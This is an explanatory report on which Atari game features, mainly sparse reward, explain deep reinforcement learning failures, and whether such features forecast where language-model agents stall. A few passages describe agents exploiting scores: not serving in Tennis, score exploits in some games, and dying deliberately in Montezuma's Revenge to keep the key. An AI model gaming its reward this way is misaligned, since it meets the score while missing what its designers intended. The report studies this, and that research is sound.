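# Which Game Features Predicted Deep Reinforcement Learning Failures, and Whether They Can Forecast Where AI Agents Stall

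## What did deep reinforcement learning have to do on Atari, and what counts as failure?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network chooses actions and receives a score, and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring choices more likely. Researchers at DeepMind applied this method to games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their program, the deep Q-network or DQN, learned from the pixels on the screen, with no description of the rules. By 2015 the team had run it on 49 games. It far outscored a human tester on some and scored nothing on others. No single method passed the human mark on all 57 games of an enlarged set until *Agent57* (2020), by Badia, Piot and colleagues.

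Researchers attributed the gap to properties of the games. Some games had rare rewards or dangers that arrived late, some didn't show everything the player needed on the screen, and some went on for a very long time. These explanations have become interesting again because agents built on language models, which now do office and research work, also succeed at some tasks and get stuck on others.

### How a program learns Breakout

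In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player earns points for each brick the ball hits and loses a life for each missed ball. The *state* is everything that determines what can happen next, including the ball's position and motion, the paddle's position, and which bricks remain. An *action* is one joystick input, such as moving left. The *reward* at each step is the change in the score. A *policy* is a rule that assigns every state an action or a probability for each action. An *episode* is one game from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards, which in Breakout is the final score.

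Most learners maximise a discounted sum of rewards. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. DQN used 0.99, so a reward several hundred steps away counted for very little. The final score contains no discount, but *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum.

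The quantity that DQN estimates is the *value* of an action, written Q(s,a): the discounted return that the player can expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A player who knew the values under the best possible policy would need no further strategy, because picking the action with the highest value would always be right. Those values also have to agree with one another. On average,

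Q(s,a) = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)

where r is the reward that follows the action, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. DQN starts with a network that gives meaningless values and pushes them towards this agreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which reused DQN's settings, lists them in enough detail to follow the procedure:

1. The program shrinks the last four frames to grey images of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks them.
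2. A network of a type suited to images takes the stack and outputs one number for each joystick action, its estimate of Q(s,a).
3. With probability ε the program takes a random action; otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps, so play begins as pure chance and keeps a random element throughout training.
4. The program repeats the action for four frames, then stores what happened (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory of a million such records.
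5. Every four steps it draws 32 records at random and adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the right-hand side of the equation. A second copy of the network, refreshed every 10,000 steps, supplies that right-hand side, which keeps the target from shifting at every adjustment.

Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched off experience replay, which draws old records at random.

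In Breakout, the agent first hits a brick by acting at random. That hit raises the estimated value of the moments just before it, and later updates raise the value of earlier moments, back to the paddle movement that sent the ball upwards. This process can't begin in a game where random actions never score a point.

### The benchmark and its human reference

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced free software of the same name, built on an Atari emulator. It lets researchers use each game as a standard learning problem. The learning program receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, sends back one of 18 joystick actions, and gets the change in score as its reward. The emulated console produces 60 frames a second. In the original experiments, an episode ended when the game did or after five minutes (18,000 frames), whichever came first.

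This setup is useful for studying why learning fails for two reasons. Game companies had designed the Atari games decades earlier for human players, so no researcher built in the difficulties. DQN also used the same network design and settings on every game, so when it mastered one and made no progress in another, the explanation had to involve the games, or at least how well the fixed method suited them.

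Raw scores are no help in comparing games, since a good result is 20 points in Pong and tens of thousands in Crazy Climber. Researchers therefore convert them to a *human-normalised score*, on which random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the human tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN beat random play by 399.5 points and the human beat it by 30.1, so DQN's score relative to the human was 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. The percentage is this high in large part because the human's lead over random play was small. In Boxing that lead was only 4.2 points, and DQN's 72 points became 1,708%. Such scores also distort averages over many games. DQN's mean over the 49 games was 241%, while its median was 93.5%.

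The human in the formula was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of continuous play. The tester scored 20,182 in Seaquest, a submarine game in which a beginner recruited earlier by Bellemare and colleagues had scored 156, but was still far below the best human players. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) put recorded world records on the same scale and got a median of about 4,400%. It also rescored Rainbow, a successor to DQN, with the records as 100%, and Rainbow's median fell from roughly 200% against the tester to 4.2%. Record holders often played for hours while agents had 30 minutes, but in the paper's own tests, which used stricter rules, lifting the time limit raised Rainbow's median only from 2.6% to 2.8%.

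So "human-level" on Atari is a modest standard, and whether a middling result counts as failure depends on which human score it is compared with. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) and the Double Q-learning paper both credit their human scores to DeepMind's 2015 paper, but for Seaquest the first lists 42,055 and the second lists 20,182. DQN's 5,286 points in that game come to 12% of human performance on the first table and 26% on the second.

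The choice of human reference does not affect the worst failures. An agent that does no better than random play scores 0% whether the reference is a beginner or a world champion, because the numerator is zero. Many of the failures that matter here were close to that. Badia and colleagues observe that the best agents before theirs beat the human reference on 51 or 52 of 57 games, but often failed "to learn completely" in the rest.

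### Four features of a hard game

*Sparse reward* means that most actions earn nothing and the first reward comes only after a long run of correct actions. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer climbs through a maze of deadly rooms. Badia and colleagues describe games of this type as requiring hundreds of actions before a first reward, while Machado and colleagues describe them as requiring thousands. Researchers usually call a game *hard exploration* because its rewards are sparse. The term means that occasional random actions are not enough to find a high-scoring way to play.

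*Delayed danger* means that the harm from an action, including an irreversible mistake, appears only many steps later. In Seaquest, the submarine has a limited supply of air, and the player has to pick up a swimmer and surface before it runs out. Staying down to keep shooting looks fine until well after the player has decided to do it. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later loss or reward.

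*Partial observability* means that the agent's current input lacks some of the information it needs to choose well. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. DQN's stack of four frames shows the direction, and *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) treats the games in its experiments as fully observable with that input. The stack still omits anything that left the screen before the first of its four frames.

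*Long episodes* contain many steps between the start of a game and its end. In Atlantis, where the player defends a city against passing ships, a trained agent never dies and plays until the half-hour time limit, which is 108,000 frames, or 27,000 decisions at one every four frames. Toromanoff and colleagues count Atlantis among the easy games, so length alone cannot make a game hard. It causes problems when combined with other features, such as delayed penalties. In Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates, and the penalty for all the missed gates comes at the finish, so the agent has to work out which decisions during the run caused it.

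### Language-model agents and three things called failure

A *language-model agent* is a language model together with its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of action and observation. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 20 Atari games. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model the rules of the game, the current frame, the three most recent turns and the three most recent turns that earned a reward. The model replies with a short written thought and up to ten actions, and the game pauses while it computes. A run lasts 30 seconds of game time, or about 300 actions. Unlike DQN, the model does not change its weights as it plays. It relies on its earlier training, and anything it learns about the game during play has to fit in the prompt. For 16 of the games, the researchers could also test a reinforcement learning agent trained for that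 one game. These specialist agents came first on 14 of the 16, ahead of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both since superseded).

People use the word "failure" for three different things in this area, and a good explanation of one may be useless for another.

Most of the Atari literature is about learners that fail to improve over a whole course of training. DQN, for example, still scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, the same as random play.

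After training, an agent can also *stall*, meaning that it stops making progress before the task is done because it loops, drifts or gives up. In Breakout, no new ball appears after a lost one until the player presses a button, so an agent that does not press it can wait indefinitely. Fu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper Google model, on the game with two kinds of memory. When the prompt carried the full transcript of the run, the model did nothing in 48.8% of its turns in the second half of play. With a short selected history, the figure was 0.7%. The model and the game were the same in both conditions, so Breakout's features could not have predicted the difference, and other forecasts based on the task alone may also miss stalls.

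An agent can be motionless without being stalled. In Tennis, early reinforcement learning agents could avoid losing points by not serving, and Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing beat every learning method they tried. This looks much the same as in Breakout, where the player also does not start the next point. But the Tennis agent was following the best policy its training had found, and more memory would not have helped it.

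The last sense applies to whole categories of work. A *lagging task class* is a kind of task on which success stays low while success on other tasks of similar length rises. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a possible example. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The estimates for different kinds of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. That gap is from a single month, so it doesn't show whether success on serving code stayed low while other work of the same length improved.

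Researchers introduced the four features (sparse reward, delayed danger, partial observability and long episodes) to explain the first kind of failure, in learners that began with random joystick movements and had only the score to guide them. A language-model agent starts with a great deal of knowledge and usually has written instructions, so it need not fail at a sparse-reward task for the reason DQN failed at Montezuma's Revenge, though it might fail for another reason. The question is whether the four features predicted where deep reinforcement learning would fail or only described the failures after the scores were known, and whether the same features, or related ones that can be measured, can forecast which real tasks language-model agents will fail at.

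## Which Atari games did deep reinforcement learning fail on, and what did they share?

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) tested DQN on 49 Atari games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, and counted its play as human-level if it scored at least 75% on the human-normalised scale. DQN reached that threshold on 29 games and fell short on 20. The paper still lists River Raid, a shooting game, among the games at which DQN excelled, although that game ranked thirteenth from the bottom and fell below the threshold.

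The four worst results were these:

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human tester | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | about 4,400 | 0% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 1,788 | 69,571 | 2.5% |
| Gravitar | 173 | 307 | 2,672 | 5.4% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 328 | 4,335 | 6.2% |

DQN's 2.5% in Private Eye probably overstates how well it played. The standard deviation over the test games was 5,473, three times the average, so most of the points must have come from a few lucky games. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) repeated the experiment with a faster version of DQN, which scored 103. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reports that DQN also did slightly worse than random play in Private Eye and Gravitar when it started from positions a human player had reached.

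Rewards are rare in the first three games. In Frostbite, however, the player earns points often, and the low score proved much easier to raise. The faster DQN reached 59.5% there, and *Learning to Play in a Day* (2016) reached 92% with a changed learning rule. The other three games stayed below 10% in both papers.

### Sorting the games by how hard they are to explore

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to say what the games deep reinforcement learning failed on have in common. It separated hard-exploration games, such as Pitfall!, from easy ones, such as Space Invaders, where occasional random actions provide enough exploration.

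They then divided both the easy and the hard games. Some easy games, such as Kung-Fu Master, have a *score exploit*, a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. They divided the hard games by how often the player receives reward. Ms. Pac-Man has dense reward, since the player collects points throughout the maze, and Montezuma's Revenge has sparse reward.

The taxonomy lists seven games as having hard exploration and sparse rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reprinted the taxonomy and listed DQN scores for all seven. DQN scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, 147 in Private Eye, 163 in Venture, 473 in Gravitar and 3,483 in Solaris. In Pitfall! it scored −286, which is worse than standing still. The exception was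 Freeway, where DQN scored 30.8, about the same as a human.

The taxonomy sorts 46 of the 49 games in the 2015 DQN paper into groups (all but Tennis, Time Pilot and Video Pinball), so readers can easily check the groups against DQN's results.

| Group | Games with a 2015 score | Below the 75% bar | At or above 100% | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no score exploit | 24 | 8 | 13 | Asteroids, 7% |
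| Easy, score exploit | 8 | 1 | 6 | Seaquest, 26% |
| Hard, dense reward | 9 | 7 | 0 | Frostbite, 6% |
| Hard, sparse reward | 5 | 4 | 1 | Montezuma's Revenge, 0% |

The division into easy and hard games correlated with DQN's results. DQN missed the bar on 11 of the 14 hard games and 9 of the 32 easy ones. If the labels had been assigned at random, a gap that wide would occur about once in 500 times. The two hard games with dense reward that passed, H.E.R.O. and Q*bert, barely did so and would have failed with the bar at 80%.

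Whether a hard game has dense or sparse reward predicts failure much less well. DQN fell short on most of the games in both hard groups, and sparse games make up only 4 of its 20 failures. Its three lowest scores across all 49 games were in sparse games (Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Gravitar), whereas it got 43% in Alien and 44% in Amidar, two hard games with dense reward. Sparse reward fairly describes the games where DQN learned next to nothing, but it does not account for the larger number where DQN learned something and stopped well short of the tester.

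### Games that don't fit

In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the far side. Although this reward is sparse, *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN scored 102% of human performance. DQN probably succeeded because the chicken's route is so simple. To test a way of counting rare events, Bellemare's team wrote a policy that alternated between waiting and pushing the joystick up, for 250,000 frames at a time. The policy never dodged a car, but the chicken had still been at the top of the screen 1,285 times by the end, which suggests that a learner can find this reward by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and walk back to a door just to leave the first room.

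But A3C, a method that trains several copies of an agent in parallel, scored 0 in Freeway after 200 million frames in tests by Bellemare and colleagues. It also scored 0 in Enduro, a car-racing game from the easy group in which DQN scored 348. Whether a game is hard to explore evidently depends on the algorithm as well as on the game.

DQN also did badly on some games in the easy group. It scored only 7% in Asteroids, its fifth-worst game, and 15% in Bowling. In Asterix, also in the easy group, it reached 70% from the normal start but did worse than random play from human starting positions. Double DQN, a variant that uses one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value, scored 5,285 from those same positions, or about 69%. The change leaves the random exploration alone and corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate how good its actions are, a kind of fault that none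 of the four features describes.

How one defines failure also changes which games look hard. Bellemare's team listed the games in which DQN scored no more than 150% of what random play gets. There were ten:

- Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, from the hard, sparse group
- Surround, from the hard group with dense reward
- Asteroids, Double Dunk, Ice Hockey and Skiing, from the easy group
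- Tennis and Time Pilot, which the taxonomy leaves out.

Skiing's late penalty, which has little to do with exploration, probably explains why it is on the list. Ice Hockey, Tennis and Time Pilot had all cleared the 75% threshold in 2015, but the later tests were harder. The console replaced a quarter of the agent's inputs with the previous action, and the agent no longer got a signal when it lost a life. Private Eye is not on the list. DQN scored 70 points there, which was nearly three times the random score but less than a tenth of a percent of the human score.

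### Two attempts to measure difficulty

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. An examiner who has only a table of right and wrong answers can work out from it both how able each student is and how difficult each question is. Here the students are learning algorithms and the questions are games. The model is

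P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the algorithm, b is the difficulty of the game, and a is the game's *discrimination*, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. An algorithm whose ability equals a game's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If a is 1 and the algorithm is one unit better than that, its chance is 73%. Nobody knows θ, a or b in advance, so the program starts with a guess at the abilities, fits the games to them, fits the abilities to the games, and repeats.

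For Atari, the researchers collected published results for about 40 techniques on the 49 games, and counted a technique as successful on a game if it matched or beat the human score. They also collected results from the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), which uses simple two-dimensional games and lets programs look ahead with a simulator. These results covered 23 programs, 49 games with five levels each, and 28,175 attempts in all. A program counted as successful on a level if it won at least as often as it lost.

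No technique reached the human score in Alien, Asteroids, Bowling, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man or Private Eye. The model can't estimate the difficulty of a game that every technique fails, so these seven have no difficulty estimate. It also dropped Krull, which every technique passed. The seven games are a good sample of what the algorithms of the time could not do, but they don't share a type. Three come from the hard group with sparse reward, two from the hard group with dense reward, and two from the easy group.

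Difficulty ranged from −10.5 to 8.2 across the remaining 41 games. Discrimination was positive in 37 of them, meaning that techniques that did well overall were more likely to succeed on those games. The same was true of 148 of the 154 GVGAI levels that the model could fit. Difficulty is therefore fairly consistent across techniques, at least within each collection. The Atari result is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because many of the 40 techniques were variants of DQN and would tend to fail on the same games. Tennis was the most difficult game, but its discrimination was negative because weaker techniques passed it more often than stronger ones, probably because of the trick of never serving.

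Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also measured how consistently each technique performed on games of similar difficulty. The correlation between consistency and ability was close to zero (−0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for GVGAI), so better techniques were no more consistent than worse ones. A technique's overall ability and a game's difficulty therefore leave much of the technique's performance unexplained.

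None of this explains why a game is difficult. The fitted number depends only on which algorithms passed and which failed, and it can change when new algorithms are added to the table. The two researchers doubted that difficulty could be estimated from features such as a game's size or number of characters, but they did not test this.

For a master's thesis at Boğaziçi University, *The Effect of Game Complexity on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Emekligil (2018) played 45 Atari games and coded each one on nine features. These included whether the game has enemies, whether it has a time limit, whether the player can die, whether there are rewards along the way, and how many actions in a row it takes to reach the goal. Emekligil then grouped the games by these features and again by the shape of DQN's learning curve, and found no direct correlation between the two groupings.

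This is the closest to a direct test of game features on Atari from those years. The result was negative, but the test was not strong. Emekligil compared the groupings by eye and reported no correlation coefficient. One of the methods for grouping the curves also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1. This hides how well DQN performed, which matters most here. A game in which DQN reached only 5% of human performance can look like one in which it reached 500%. Montezuma's Revenge was not among the 45 games.

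The second half of the thesis is more useful because Emekligil changed one feature at a time. DQN had to steer a dot to a target in a maze, and Emekligil ran training five times on each version of the maze. Larger mazes and mazes with dividing walls took longer to learn. Enemies also slowed learning, but four slowed it about as much as one. A small reward at the halfway gate made no difference in the smallest maze but helped in the largest, as one would expect if a long distance to the first reward slows learning.

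The same feature could help or hinder learning. In a simplified Pac-Man, a reward along the route helped when there were enemies. Without enemies, it slowed learning because the agent collected the reward and then stayed near it. By then, the rate of random actions had fallen to its minimum, so the agent seldom reached the real goal by chance. A checklist that treats rewards along the route as making a game easier would be wrong about the version without enemies.

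### Did anyone predict the failures?

The common claim that sparse reward predicted where DQN would fail is doubtful, given the dates. DQN's results appeared in February 2015 and the taxonomy of games in 2016. Bellemare and Ostrovski worked on both papers, so they knew which games DQN had done badly on when they sorted them.

A bigger problem is that the definitions are partly circular. The taxonomy calls a game hard when occasional random actions, which are how DQN explores, are not enough. Saying that DQN fails on hard games is therefore close to saying that it fails where its way of exploring fails. Ostrovski and colleagues are even more direct about the main easy group, which they describe as the games where "DQN-like agents achieve human-level or higher performance". That description can't be used to forecast DQN's results because it already includes them. It is also not quite accurate,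 since DQN missed the bar on 8 of the 24 games in that group for which there are 2015 scores. The labels seem to mix results with the judgement of the researchers, who did call the taxonomy rough.

The labels "dense" and "sparse" are better in this respect, because someone could choose between them without training an agent. But the taxonomy has no cut-off, such as a number of steps before the first reward, and the labels are used only for games already in the hard group. An easy game with rare rewards would just be listed as "easy", so we can't count how many sparse-reward games DQN learned without trouble. Without that count, we can't tell how well sparse reward predicts failure.

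Researchers have blamed different features for the failure in Montezuma's Revenge. Mnih and colleagues attributed it to a need for "temporally extended planning", and a year later Bellemare's team attributed it to sparse reward. Both could be right. The game has rare rewards, deadly traps, rooms that the player can't see from the current one, and long chains of actions, so its score of 0 fits both explanations equally well. Separating them would require games that have some of these features but not others, and the 2015 results include only five hard, sparse games, which is too few. If one of those games crossed the threshold for failure, the group's failure rate would change from 80% to 60% or 100%.

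The taxonomy was better at identifying which games an exploration bonus would help, a question still open when it was published. Ostrovski's team gave DQN an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens and compared it with ordinary DQN on 57 games. The largest gains were in games already classed as hard in the taxonomy, especially those with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. Some of the same researchers had seen a similar bonus work in Montezuma's Revenge, so the result hardly surprised them, but it is evidence that exploration was the problem the sparse-reward games shared.

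## Why did sparse reward stop agents from learning?

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with a reward only at the far end. At each step it chooses among A actions, one of which moves it forward, while the others send it back to the start. An agent that picks at random is right with probability 1/A. If it has to be right N times in a row, its chance of reaching the reward on any one attempt is

(1/A) × (1/A) × … × (1/A) = A^(−N)

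and it needs about A^N attempts on average. Each extra step in the corridor multiplies that number by A.

| Correct actions in a row | Average attempts, 2 actions | Average attempts, 18 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1.9 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.6 trillion |
| 20 | 1.05 million | about 10^25 |

DQN made 50 million decisions in its 200 million frames per game. If it had chosen among the 18 joystick inputs at random each time, it would probably have found a specific sequence of six actions, but probably not one of seven.

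Until the agent reaches the reward, it gets no information from training about which actions are better. If every reward so far has been 0, a network that gives every action a value of 0 satisfies DQN's value equation perfectly, and all the actions tie. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) describes the problem more generally as a flat expected return, which gives no direction for improvement to an algorithm that works by following its slope. The agent then has no better option than to keep choosing at random, which has already failed to reach the reward.

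### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) splits the route to it into five stages: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a rolling skull and up a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of getting through each stage. The paper reports that random play earns a reward about once every 500,000 steps. If an attempt lasted, for illustration, 100 steps, random play would succeed once in 5,000 attempts, about the same rate as five stages with an 18% chance each.

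The corridor formula would have predicted far more attempts, about 10^125 for a hundred exact choices out of 18. Random play does much better because a great many sequences of moves lead to the key, and a wrong move on a ladder often only delays the agent. The number of actions before the first reward is therefore a poor guide to how hard the reward is to find.

It also makes DQN's score of 0 harder to explain. At one reward per 500,000 steps, 50 million random decisions would have found the key about 100 times. DQN probably found it less often, since it soon took only a tenth of its actions at random, but the key was unlikely to be out of reach. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about the early agents, whose trouble with the game was "not necessarily a failure of exploration". The paper notes that a random agent even escapes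 the first room once every few million steps.

DQN may have found the key but learned too little from it. It samples eight old records for every new one it stores, so it replays each record about eight times on average before discarding it. That is little practice with a rare event, especially when the value of the key has to pass back through a long chain of earlier moves. When reward is sparse, the agent therefore seldom finds a reward and has few examples to learn from when it does.

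### Starting next to the reward

Salimans and Chen got around the problem by changing where the agent started. They recorded one playthrough of Montezuma's Revenge, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and saved the state of the game along the way. Training began near the end of the recording. Once at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched the recorded score from there, the program moved the starting point back a little. For the first key, the agent started one jump away from it, then halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, and so on back to the beginning.

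In a corridor, this replaces one search through A^N sequences with N short searches. Salimans and Chen estimate that the time needed then grows with N² rather than exponentially, and their simulations of such a corridor showed the same pattern. With two actions and a corridor 20 steps long, the agent needs roughly 400 steps instead of a million.

On the real game, the agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the 71,500 in the recording, after about 50 billion frames of training. The rewards were still sparse, so sparsity did not stop an agent that started in the right places. But starting near a reward also shortens the delay between acting and receiving it, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of finding the key from the difficulty of learning from it. The agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the emulator randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, a standard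 test known as *sticky actions*. The method worked much less well on Pitfall! and Gravitar.

### Paying the agent to explore

Most researchers wanted an agent that could learn without recordings of human play. They usually added an *exploration bonus*, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which gives the agent something to learn from long before it scores a point.

The obvious way to measure unfamiliarity is to count visits, but an Atari agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues solved this with a *pseudo-count*. A statistical model estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If ρ is its estimate for a screen before the latest visit and ρ′ is its estimate afterwards, the pseudo-count is

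N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Seeing a familiar screen again hardly changes the model, so the denominator is small and the count is large. For example, if a model only tracks frequencies and the agent has seen a screen 10 times in 10,000, one more sighting raises the screen's probability from ρ = 10/10,000 to ρ′ = 11/10,001, and the formula gives a count of 10. With a better model, seeing one screen also raises the counts of similar screens. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the count, or 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.016 for one with a count of 10.

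After 50 million frames, DQN with this bonus had visited 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, compared with two without it. It averaged 3,439 points after 100 million frames, and one run reached 6,600. Bellemare's team also trained the agent partly on the total reward that followed each action, so that a distant reward could change the estimated value of much earlier actions in a single update. Without this second change, the agent still explored more widely, but its performance soon collapsed.

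The game's rules for dying also helped the agent. The player has to carry the key back across the first room, and the screens on the way back look almost the same as those on the way out, so they earn little bonus. With six lives, the agent could avoid this trip by taking the key and then dying, which put it back at the start with the key in hand. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe a test in which an agent with only one life never got out of the room.

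*Random network distillation*, a method by Burda and colleagues, uses prediction error to measure how unfamiliar a screen is. One neural network has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. A second network trains on the screens the agent visits to predict the first network's output. It predicts well for screens like those it has seen and poorly for others, so its squared error serves as the bonus.

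Earlier methods trained a network to predict the next screen and gave the agent a bonus when the prediction was wrong, so the agent could get stuck watching anything random, such as static on a television. Burda's team saw this in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with such a bonus went back and forth between two rooms because sticky actions made each crossing unpredictable. The agent scored 400. In random network distillation, what the network has to predict depends only on the current screen, so chance events stop producing a bonus once the screens are familiar. The method can still fail if the screens themselves keep changing. Catacora Ocana and colleagues cite two experiments in which random noise drawn over the picture cut the method's score to nearly zero.

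Random network distillation, which adds a curiosity bonus to the standard algorithm PPO, averaged 8,152 in Montezuma's Revenge after nearly 2 billion frames of training, above the human average of 4,753. Even agents that never received the game's score found more than half of the rooms, which is good evidence that curiosity alone leads to rewards in this game. But PPO without the bonus still averaged 2,497. It had about ten times as much experience as DQN and a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, which gives distant rewards more weight. In the same paper, raising the discount factor for game rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the agent with the bonus. So part of what looked like an exploration problem went away with more training and more weight on distant rewards.

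In Pitfall!, neither version found a single positive reward. PPO scored 0 and random network distillation scored −3.

### Going back before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, blamed two faults for the limits of exploration bonuses.

*Detachment* means the algorithm loses track of a promising place. For example, an agent with two long corridors to explore might explore part of the left one, using up the bonuses there, and then happen to spend a long time in the right one. By then the network may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored end of the left corridor, and no bonuses remain along the way to lead the agent back.

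*Derailment* means the agent's own random actions stop it from returning to a place it has already reached. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time has a 0.9^100 chance, or about one in 38,000, of getting through 100 steps without a random action. In a room full of traps, many random actions are fatal, though not all. Cutting the rate of random actions to 1% raises the chance to 37%, but then the agent hardly explores when it arrives.

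Their algorithm, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. It keeps an archive of places the agent has reached. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens that look the same as one place.
2. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has visited less.
3. It returns there by loading a saved state of the emulator, so no random action can interfere.
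4. It takes random actions for 100 steps, usually repeating the previous one so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
5. It adds any new places to the archive. If it has found a better route to an old place, it replaces the old route.

Go-Explore's first phase produces a list of moves that works only if the game plays out identically each time. A second phase therefore trains a network with sticky actions on, using a version of Salimans and Chen's backward method that learns from Go-Explore's own best runs instead of the human recording.

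The scores below are averages, and the methods had very different kinds of help.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | 0 | None |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,439 | −156 (with A3C) | None |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 | None |
| Backward training | 74,500 (10,000 with sticky actions) | No score given | Human recording, saved states |
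| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 | Saved states |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | Saved states, character's position and room |
| Go-Explore without saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 | Character's position and room |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the version of Go-Explore with game knowledge also tracked the level and the keys the character held. Its score beat the human world record of 1.2 million. The version without saved states used a network that learned to return to places in the archive, so loading states was useful but not essential. The table isn't a fair comparison, though, because Go-Explore's basic version used 2 billion frames to explore and another 10 billion to train the final network.

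Go-Explore still provides the best evidence that exploration was a large part of the problem. Its basic version explored using only random actions, which had failed for DQN, yet it found high-scoring routes in both games. It did so by starting each random search from a useful position, which makes N much smaller in the corridor formula.

Ecoffet's team also tested agents on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, and an agent with a count-based bonus found none in two billion. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves within 20 million frames. The agents with the bonus all discovered how to grip the object, but in 18 of 20 runs they gripped it less than a tenth as often as they touched it. This fits derailment, because the agents found the next step but could not reliably repeat it.

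### When the bonuses stopped helping

Papers on exploration bonuses often changed several things at once, including the learning algorithm and the amount of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) held these fixed in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added each bonus in turn to Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, and trained every agent for 200 million frames. For comparison, they trained Rainbow with *ε-greedy* exploration, DQN's method of taking a random action with a small probability ε.

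In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with an exploration bonus consistently reached 2,500 points, while ε-greedy agents did poorly. Agents using the 2016 pseudo-count, the oldest bonus tested, reached about 5,000 points and did as well as those using newer bonuses.

These gains did not carry over. On five of the six hard-exploration games, agents with bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy, and in Gravitar ε-greedy beat them by a wide margin. The bonuses tended to hurt performance on games where exploration was easy. The pseudo-count agent did worse than ε-greedy on all of these games except Seaquest.

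The comparison put the bonuses at some disadvantage. Ali Taïga's team tuned them only on Montezuma's Revenge, and tested random network distillation with about a tenth of the training used in the original paper and without that paper's other techniques. With the longer training, Burda and colleagues had found that the method scored far higher than PPO in Venture (1,859 against 0) and Private Eye (8,666 against 105).

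Even so, the result weakens the claim that sparsity itself was the obstacle. Ali Taïga and colleagues argue that the "hard" labels reflected DQN's results and should be re-examined with a stronger agent. They also argue that better credit assignment, rather than better exploration, may explain much of the later progress.

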